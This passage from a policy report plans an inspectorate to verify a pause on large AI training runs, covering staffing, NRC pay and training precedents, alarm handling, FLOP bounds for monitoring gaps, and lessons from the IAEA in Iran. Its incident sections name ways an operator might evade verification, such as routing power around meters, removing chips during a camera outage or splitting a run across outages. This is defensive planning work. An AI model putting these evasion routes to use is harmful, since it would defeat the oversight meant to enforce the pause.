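At each site, ten of the 25 people would staff the gate, check seals and go on patrol. Eight would have experience building or running data centers, and each patrol would pair one of them with one of the ten. The eight would also serve as instrument technician, site chief and deputy. Six would analyse power and network data, mostly from the control room. One would have worked on large training runs and could judge whether an unusual job in the logs might be part of one.

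The table compares NRC pay for similar work with what these people might earn elsewhere. The outside figures are planning assumptions. Developers' pay in particular varies widely, and much of it may come as shares.

| Group | People at four sites | NRC pay for similar work | Assumed outside pay | Gap at the top of the NRC range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and seal inspectors | 40 | $137,000–178,000 | $90,000 | None |
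| Data center engineers | 32 | $126,000–161,000 | $160,000 | None |
| Network and power analysts | 24 | $75,000–197,000 | $190,000 | None |
| Large-scale training specialists | 4 | $75,000–197,000 | $700,000 | About $500,000 |

The first range comes from the NRC's *Senior Physical Security Inspector Job in Arlington, TX* (2026). This is a senior post, so an AI inspectorate could pay its gate staff less. The second range combines the NRC's special pay scale for resident inspectors (2025) with the local supplement of 27.62 percent for a plant in Minnesota. Senior residents earn more, and the NRC's *Senior Resident Inspector (BWR/TL)* (2026) offered $143,957 to $183,224 at a plant in Washington State. The last two rows use the salary range from an NRC advertisement for data scientists. Its upper limit of $197,200 is also the 2026 ceiling on most federal professional salaries.

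Closing the pay gap for four training specialists would cost about $2 million a year. The developer would lose that much in about eight hours if 680 racks had to stay off for lack of verification. Even if developers paid $2 million per person, the total gap would be about $7.2 million a year. The inspectorate could afford that, but Congress would have to let it pay a few people far above the federal pay ceiling.

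The NRC also pays bonuses to keep inspectors in places where few engineers want to live, and similar bonuses would help at remote data centers. Resident inspectors may receive 15 percent of their pay each year for staying, and a one-time payment of 15 to 50 percent for moving, depending on the site. According to an NRC advertisement, the first retention payment comes after 26 pay periods, or about a year. A six-month pause would end before then, so its inspectorate should pay the retention bonus when the pause ends.

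### How the NRC trains residents

New residents start in the Resident Inspector Development Program at a regional office, where they combine classroom courses with supervised inspections. They have two years to qualify fully and must then seek a post at a reactor.

The agency has found ways to speed up the first stage. In a pilot that replaced some study with practice at plants, the average time to basic qualification fell by 24 percent, or about 1.7 months, according to the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2025). That implies a drop from about seven months to a little over five. Staff can also skip courses they don't need, for example by passing a two-hour exam instead of taking a 72-hour course on power plant engineering.

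One regional office is splitting a specialised qualification into two tiers, so that inspectors can check ordinary welds without years of training on the most complex equipment. An AI inspectorate could also tier its qualifications. A recruit might learn to check seals, trace cables and record serial numbers in a few weeks, then start work at the gate while learning to interpret power data. Inspectors should not assess AI training logs unsupervised until they have passed a test on logs that contain planted violations.

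The inspectorate also needs to record which qualifications each inspector holds. The *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Qualification Programs* (2025), by the agency's Office of the Inspector General, checked 148 people in jobs that required particular qualifications. It found that 41 were still in training, and managers could not produce records for another seven. The sample consisted of technical reviewers and security analysts, so it is weak evidence about residents, but an earlier inquiry found that residents in one region had inspected spent-fuel stores without the proper qualification. A developer accused of breaking a pause would ask whether the inspector was qualified, and the inspectorate would need to answer the same day.

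### Attrition and the hiring freeze

The NRC had much more trouble replacing staff in 2025. Under a hiring freeze, a senior official or the Commission had to approve every exception. Attrition rose from 7.6 percent in fiscal year 2024 to 12.4 percent in fiscal year 2025, and headcount fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026. These figures come from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026).

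People disagree about how much harm this did. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 people in 16 months and hired 59. Many of those who left were senior experts, and he called the trend "unsustainable", according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Freedom Bunker, which defends the agency's changes, points out that most of the people the auditors consulted were not worried about safety and that hires had overtaken departures by spring 2026. The auditors thought it was too soon to tell whether simpler procedures had made up for the losses.

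The same losses would harm a new inspectorate more because it would have no older staff to fall back on. In 2024, the NRC took an average of 137 days to hire someone, against a federal target of 80. Basic qualification takes a little over five more months, so replacing an inspector takes about ten months. At 12.4 percent attrition, an inspectorate of 100 would lose about 12 people a year, leaving about ten posts empty or filled by trainees at any time. It should therefore employ about 110 people to keep 100 qualified inspectors at work.

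Hiring can go faster. In 2025, the NRC advertised senior resident posts at seven sites and filled five, making the offers within 45 days. But senior posts need experienced inspectors, and a new inspectorate would have none to promote. A pause law should exempt the inspectorate from government-wide hiring freezes and let it hire directly, as the NRC already does for engineers and data scientists.

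### The NRC's cybersecurity inspectors

The closest comparison is the small group of inspectors who check the computer systems at nuclear reactors. NRC OIG's *Audit of NRC's Cyber Security Inspections at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) warned that demographic and resource constraints would make this group hard to staff. It recommended that the agency consider measures such as hiring flexibilities and internal rotations.

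Seven years later, NRC OIG's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) judged the programme "fundamentally robust" and did not report a shortage. The NRC had 24 qualified cybersecurity inspectors, who averaged about three years' experience, but eight had less than one year. Refresher training was limited. Because of scheduling problems, the NRC had not requested the quarterly sessions its contractor was supposed to offer.

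This success is only modest evidence that an AI inspectorate could find enough technical staff. From 2026, the NRC plans 19 cybersecurity inspections a year, each with about 70 hours of direct inspection, for a total of about 1,330 hours. The four round-the-clock posts at the example site would take 35,040 hours a year. The NRC can use inspectors who also check electrical systems and fire protection, but a data center would need people full time.

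### Other sources of skill and their effect on independence

Contractors can fill gaps quickly. Since 2026, each NRC cybersecurity team has had two inspectors and one contractor, who provides expertise but cannot speak for the agency. An AI inspectorate should likewise have its own staff choose what to check and sign the findings. It should also reject firms that do significant business with AI developers, even though this would exclude some of the best-qualified ones.

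**Secondments** bring in people on loan from employers they will return to. National laboratories, electricity regulators and the NRC itself could lend engineers with little conflict of interest. A rival developer could lend stronger specialists, but they might look for the inspected company's secrets, and they would return to an employer that gains if that company is accused. University researchers fall in between, since some depend on developers for research money or computing.

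**Retired engineers** are less likely to want a job from the operator, although they may still own its shares. The NRC's recent losses have created an unusual supply of candidates, with about 740 people leaving between July 2024 and June 2026, nine in ten of them by retiring or resigning. Those who worked as inspectors already know how to question technicians and write findings that hold up when challenged, and they could learn the layout of a data center much faster than a new graduate could learn inspection. Retired AI researchers would be less useful because training methods change quickly.

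**Central analysts** allow a few people with the scarcest skills to serve many sites. If each of 30 sites needed a training specialist for one day a week, eight people could cover them all. They would also be less exposed to capture, because they would not work beside the operator's staff every day. The NRC already shares specialists this way. At the Palisades plant in Michigan, which is preparing to restart, staff from other regions and headquarters provided about half of the inspections. Central analysts would see several developers' secrets, so the strictest rules on later employment should apply to them.

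**AI tools** could sort alarms, compare logs and draft reports. The NRC's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, wants such tools to cut inspectors' administrative work without compromising the independence of the agency's decisions, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. That is still a goal. At the example site, halving the time spent on the gate log, sensor review and daily report would save 1.5 hours per eight-hour shift. The site would still need all its round-the-clock posts, because someone has to be at the gate.

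The inspectorate should not use a model from the paused developer or one of its competitors to look for violations. An open-weight model running on the inspectorate's own machines would be safer, even if less capable. Staff should test it regularly by planting false entries in real logs.

### Shares, job offers and cooling-off periods

An inspector who owns shares in the paused developer loses money by reporting a violation, and one who owns shares in a rival may gain. The NRC requires senior residents to disclose their finances and report holdings of restricted shares, although the advertisement for its trainee programme lists neither requirement. Such rules need enforcement, and NRC OIG (2025) lists an investigation into prohibited shareholdings by NRC employees.

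For AI inspectors, the ban on owning shares should cover developers, their largest investors and the main chip suppliers. Most gate inspectors and electricians could sell any such shares within a day, but a former AI researcher might have most of their wealth in a private company whose shares are hard to sell. The inspectorate could pay such people for advice on how a developer might hide a run, without giving them access to a site or a say in the findings.

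Job offers are harder to control. Federal law already bars government employees from working on matters that affect a company they are negotiating a job with. An AI inspectorate should also require inspectors to report every job approach from an operator, even those they turn down. If an inspector wants to pursue one, the inspectorate should move them off the site that day.

A cooling-off period delays an inspector's move to industry. A one-year wait before joining any developer would be reasonable for specialists in AI training, because every developer would value what they had learned. A gate inspector would only need to wait before joining the operator they had inspected. The inspectorate could pay the specialists' salaries during the wait, which would cost about $800,000 for four people at the federal pay ceiling.

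These rules exclude the largest share of candidates in the specialties where candidates are already scarcest. Suppose 400 people in the country know enough about large training runs and would consider the work. If half hold shares they cannot or will not sell, 200 remain. If 60 percent of those refuse a one-year wait, 80 remain. To hire eight specialists, the inspectorate would have to persuade one in ten of them. On these invented figures, it could probably keep strict rules if it paid enough. Requiring US citizenship, as the NRC does, would shrink the pool further.

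### Fielding the first 100

The schedule below assumes that the inspectorate starts with money and legal authority but no staff. It uses the NRC's times for hiring and basic qualification, with a shorter course for recruits who only need to staff a gate, check seals or watch meters.

| Time after the order | People available | What they could cover at four sites |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 15 on loan from other agencies | Locking the breakers and sealing idle rows |
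| Week 6 | 30, including contractors and retired inspectors | One person at each site at all hours, and ten counting chips |
| Month 5 | 65, including the first direct hires | Three of the four posts at all hours, with five analysts |
| Month 13 | 100 | Full teams with basic qualification |

The last row allows ten months to hire and train a recruit, plus three months because the inspectorate could not hire everyone at once. The NRC hired about 277 people in 2024, or 23 a month, and a new body would probably not hire faster. Security clearances could add further delay. The NRC can let recruits start under a temporary waiver after checking their education, references, credit and criminal records. An AI inspectorate could assign these recruits to the gate but should keep them away from logs and model weights.

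In the first months, the inspectorate would have people who can seal racks but few who can tell training from inference. It should start with as much of the hardware as possible switched off, and let racks restart as analysts become available. Switching off the 1,000 running racks would cost around $260 million a month at each site, so operators would probably prefer to keep most of them running on slow connections, which take less skill to check. The inspectorate could also rely on the electricity supplier's meters, a court order to preserve logs, and reports from employees.

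A reserve would shorten the wait. The NRC's cybersecurity inspectors have other duties and stay qualified by attending an annual meeting and joining at least one inspection every three years. An AI inspectorate could train 100 engineers and inspectors from other agencies the same way, but should also hold a week-long exercise for them every year at a working data center. At the cost per person assumed earlier, their time would cost about $0.7 to $1.4 million a year.

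## Responding to a broken seal, a camera outage or unexplained activity

Inspectors at a large data center would face an alarm almost every day, nearly always with an innocent cause. They would still have to treat each one as the possible start of a forbidden run until they could show how much computing the incident could have hidden. When a gap in the record stays open, part of it can become impossible to reconstruct, as has happened to the IAEA in Iran.

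### Why most alarms will be innocent

Suppose inspectors use 1,400 seals at the example site, or one per rack, including those on network ports. If 0.5 percent of seals fail by accident each year, because a trolley hits one or the adhesive dries out, the site will average about seven broken seals a year. The chance of a year with none is only about 1 in 1,100, so if inspectors report none, they may be leaving some out. The chance of 15 or more is about 0.6 percent, so that many would justify an investigation even if each break had a plausible explanation.

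Which seals break matters as well as how many. Reopening an idle row means breaking three seals. If seals fail independently, the chance that all three on any of the 20 idle rows fail by accident in the same year is about 1 in 400,000.

Training detectors raise more alarms than seals do. A detector monitoring 100 clusters would raise an average of one false alarm a day if each cluster had a 1 percent daily chance of one. That is ten times the rate in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation.

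Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real. Let p be the share of days on which a cluster does forbidden training, d the chance that the detector catches it, and f the false-alarm rate. Then

chance of a violation, given an alarm = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If forbidden training happens on one cluster-day in 10,000 and the detector catches 90 percent of it, inspectors can expect 0.9 real alarms and about 100 false ones in 10,000 cluster-days. Fewer than 1 percent of alarms would be real. The table shows how that share changes with the rate of cheating, and with a second instrument that has the same error rates.

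| Cluster-days with forbidden training | Chance of a violation after one alarm | After alarms from two independent instruments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 99% |

One alarm therefore justifies a check but not an accusation. A second alarm from a different instrument makes the evidence much stronger, provided the two instruments don't give false alarms for the same reason. For example, if a permitted bulk job can set off both the power meter and the traffic counter, the second alarm adds little evidence.

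### From the alarm to a decision

Inspectors should follow the same steps in the same order every time, so that they do not skip any after repeated false alarms and the operator cannot influence the response.

1. **Preserve the records.** Inspectors copy the sensor data, badge logs and job logs for the affected hours, and the operator suspends automatic deletion. Nobody repairs or restarts anything in the area yet.
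2. **Ask the operator.** The operator has two hours to give a written explanation, with the names of the people involved and any work order. Inspectors should not reveal which of their instruments kept working, so that they can test the explanation against readings the operator has not seen.
3. **Inspect the hardware.** A pair of inspectors photographs and bags the broken seal, then checks the breakers, cables and chips behind it.
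4. **Compare independent readings.** Useful records include the row's power meter, the gate log and the electricity supplier's data. A record counts as independent only if the same fault, or the same person, could not have altered both.
5. **Bound the computation.** Inspectors work out the most training the chips could have done while the record was incomplete.
6. **Decide.** They clear the alarm if something other than the operator's word supports an innocent explanation. They escalate it if the records contradict the operator or point to forbidden training. Otherwise they declare it unresolved and state the bound.

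If the readings suggest that a run is still going on, the operator should switch the racks off before inspectors finish the list. At the assumed rent, a row of 20 racks earns $7,200 an hour, so switching it off for four hours would cost about $29,000. That is too much to impose after every false alarm, but reasonable when readings from two independent instruments suggest a run is continuing.

### A 12-hour camera outage over 50 racks

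Suppose a recorder fails at 8 p.m. and leaves 50 idle racks without camera coverage until 8 a.m. The outage alert also fails, and the resident inspectors work only during the day, so no inspector is there to stand in the aisle until the cameras come back.

To calculate the maximum, inspectors assume that all 50 racks started at once and trained for the full 12 hours. With 72 chips per rack, 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip and the earlier training rate of 40 percent of peak speed, the maximum is

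50 × 72 × 2.5 × 4 × 10^14 × 43,200 seconds = 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The 40 percent is a typical efficiency, not a physical limit, so inspectors should also state the result at full peak speed. Some training can use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak.

| Assumption | Maximum in 12 hours (FLOP) | Share of a 10^24 limit | Share of a 10^25 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent of peak | 1.6 × 10^23 | 16% | 1.6% |
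| Full peak speed | 3.9 × 10^23 | 39% | 3.9% |
| Full peak speed, 8-bit arithmetic | 7.8 × 10^23 | 78% | 7.8% |
| 40 percent of peak, with energy use limited to 2 percent of full load | 3.1 × 10^21 | 0.3% | 0.03% |

The last row uses the power meters, which kept working during the outage. At full load, the 50 racks would have used 78,000 kilowatt-hours. If the meters show no more than 1,560 kilowatt-hours, the racks had enough energy for about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Chips can do more work per unit of energy at lower speeds, so an inspector might double that FLOP estimate to be safe. Someone could also have run a power cable around the meters while the cameras were off, so inspectors need to check whether neighbouring rows drew more power than their declared work requires.

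All the figures are below 10^24 FLOP, but the first three exceed the 10^23 FLOP of further training that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows on an existing model. Under a limit that strict, inspectors could not dismiss the outage without data from the meters.

The calculation also assumes that nobody removed any chips. At 20 minutes per tray, ten pairs of technicians could remove 360 trays, holding 1,440 chips, in 12 hours. If someone installed those chips elsewhere, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in eight days. So inspectors should check the gate log that morning and recount all 50 racks, which would take two teams about a day and a half. If they find an altered rack, the calculation should count all the time from 8 p.m. until they have disabled that rack.

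An operator could save a training job at the end of one outage and resume it in the next. The inspectorate should therefore add up the bounds across the whole pause and all the developer's sites. Seven outages like this one might each look harmless, but at 40 percent of peak they would together be enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

### How the IAEA lost the record in Iran

In February 2021, Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers. It let the IAEA's extra monitoring equipment keep recording but kept the data in Iran, under seal. The agency hoped to recover continuity of knowledge by reading the data if Iran returned to the deal. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes an incident at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj in June 2021 that damaged equipment and destroyed data. Replacement cameras arrived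 only in December, and the agency could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing before then.

In June 2022, Iran had 27 cameras and two other monitoring devices removed. About 40 cameras stayed under Iran's separate safeguards agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if it reinstalled the equipment within three to four weeks, but that it would need much stricter measures after that.

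That September, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that even if Iran resumed cooperation, inspectors would have to establish whether the stored recordings were complete and accurate, and would still find it hard to confirm the declared number of centrifuges (quoted in The Jewish Press, 2022). By September 2025, the agency had concluded that it would not be able to restore continuity of knowledge about centrifuges and their parts, heavy water or uranium ore concentrate (IAEA, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025).

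The agency separately lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after Israel, and then the United States, attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Its inspectors had been visiting Iranian facilities almost daily until the attacks. The agency withdrew them for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The agency estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when the attacks began. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

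A year later, the agency could not verify the size of the stockpile, the number of centrifuges, or whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the attacks. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium. The agency asked for access, and Iran refused. The traffic was a good reason to inspect the site, but seeing it from a satellite could not replace an inspection. The same applies to an odd power reading at a data center.

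### What restoring the record would take

Iran would first have to submit a special report on the uranium and the bombed plants. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) calls this report indispensable. Inspectors would then have to enter the plants and measure what is there. If they found less than the estimate, they would have to determine whether the attacks had destroyed the rest or someone had moved it. Grossi, quoted by the International Crisis Group, warned that a new baseline for the monitoring Iran ended in 2021 would take considerable time to establish and would become less certain the longer the gap lasted.

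After a monitoring gap, inspectors can measure Iran's uranium again, but they cannot reconstruct its centrifuge production, because counting today's centrifuges does not show how many Iran made and moved elsewhere. Inspectors could likewise recount AI chips after a gap but could not recover a record of what the chips computed during it. An AI inspectorate should therefore keep two sealed copies of its sensor data in separate rooms, so that one incident like the one at Karaj cannot destroy both.

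Promises of access have not restored inspections at Iran's bombed nuclear sites. Grossi said in June 2026 that inspections would go ahead (Deccan Chronicle, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026), but the sites stayed closed. He asked for immediate access at a UN Security Council meeting in October (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In a report circulated on 13 November, the agency said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). Iran had let inspectors visit its Bushehr power plant twice in the previous three months, and Grossi proposed gradual steps back to normal monitoring. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of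 Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

In Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, blames the attacks for the loss of continuity. The attacks do help explain how the agency lost track of the uranium, but Iran also removed the cameras in 2022 and has kept the bombed sites closed since the attacks. Whoever is at fault, the agency still cannot say where the uranium is. If a fire closed a hall at the example site for a week, inspectors would likewise have to report that they could not verify its racks, even if the operator had done nothing wrong. Their report should state the cause separately, because any penalty should depend on it.

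### The wording of a finding

A finding of "no indication of a violation" means only that inspectors made certain checks and found nothing wrong. It is weaker than a finding that no violation occurred, which would cover everything the developer did. Its value depends on how likely the checks were to detect a violation. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the developer is cheating. If the checks would catch 95 percent of cheaters, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.6 percent. If they would catch only half, the chance is still about 5 percent.

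The finding should therefore name the sites, the dates, the size of training run that inspectors could have detected, and the total computation that gaps in the record could have hidden. For example, it could read, "From 1 to 31 March, inspectors found no indication of training above 10^25 FLOP at the four listed sites. Gaps in the record could have hidden at most 2 × 10^23 FLOP." The finding should also give the date of the last check for each row of racks. The IAEA did something similar in September 2025 by listing the most recent verification of each Iranian commitment, some from that June and others from February 2021.

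"Not able to verify" is easy to misread as an accusation. The IAEA's November report said that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted uranium, not that Iran had done so. Careless readings can have serious consequences, and The Business Times points out that military action against Iran has twice followed IAEA findings. An AI inspectorate could use four standard findings, each with its own deadline.

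| Finding | When to use it | Who receives it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| No indication of a violation | Inspectors made the planned checks and explained every alarm | Government, developer and public, monthly |
| Unresolved event | Inspectors cannot explain an alarm, but the computation it could have hidden is below the limit | Government and developer within 24 hours; public in the monthly report |
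| Not able to verify | Inspectors lack access, or the gaps could hide a forbidden run | Government and developer within 12 hours; public within a week |
| Violation | Independent records agree, and the operator has had a chance to answer | Government, developer and court at once; public within two days |

The public version can state the finding and the FLOP bound without revealing the building plans or customer data behind them. Publication should be automatic unless a judge delays it, so that neither the developer nor an embarrassed official can block it.

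The inspectorate should leave the penalty to a regulator or court. In the nuclear system, the director general reports the facts, the agency's 35-nation board decides whether they amount to non-compliance, and the Security Council can impose sanctions. Separating these roles helps protect inspectors from accusations of political motives, but it takes time. The board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. It voted 23 to three to report Iran to the Security Council 15 months later, on 9 September 2026. In that time, the 400 idle racks at the example site could have completed 11 runs of 10^26 FLOP.

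Even then, the UN Security Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China opposed the resolution and can veto any measure, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). After a similar referral in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. A domestic court can act without the consent of the developer's allies, but the pause law has to set deadlines in hours or days.

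### When the operator refuses access

If the operator refuses access, the inspectorate should follow a fixed procedure that does not require proof of bad intent. The inspector records the time and the stated reason, and the operator has one hour to open the door. If the door stays closed, the inspectorate reports that it cannot verify the racks behind it and counts them as having run at full speed since the last check. If inspectors last saw the 400 idle racks 48 hours earlier, the upper bound on the computation they could have done is 5 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 percent of peak, which is half of a 10^25 FLOP limit.

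The operator should then have to cut power to those racks from outside the closed area, where inspectors can watch the breaker and the meter. If it does not, the inspectorate goes to court the same day to seek the penalties in the access law. Once inspectors regain access, they repeat the inventory of the closed area before any rack restarts.

Operators sometimes have a genuine reason to refuse entry, since a coolant leak or an electrical fault can make a hall dangerous. An independent safety engineer should decide when people can enter, and until then the operator should help inspectors check by other means. In February 2026, the IAEA similarly offered to examine the design of Iran's new enrichment plant at an office in Tehran if it could not do so at the site.

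An operator may also claim that the inspectors are collecting information for someone else. Iran made that argument in November, after the United States offered $20 million for information about its nuclear work, and Grossi replied that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. If a pause law pays rewards to whistleblowers, it should make inspectors ineligible. An operator with evidence against one inspector could ask for a replacement, but it would have to admit another member of the team within the same hour.
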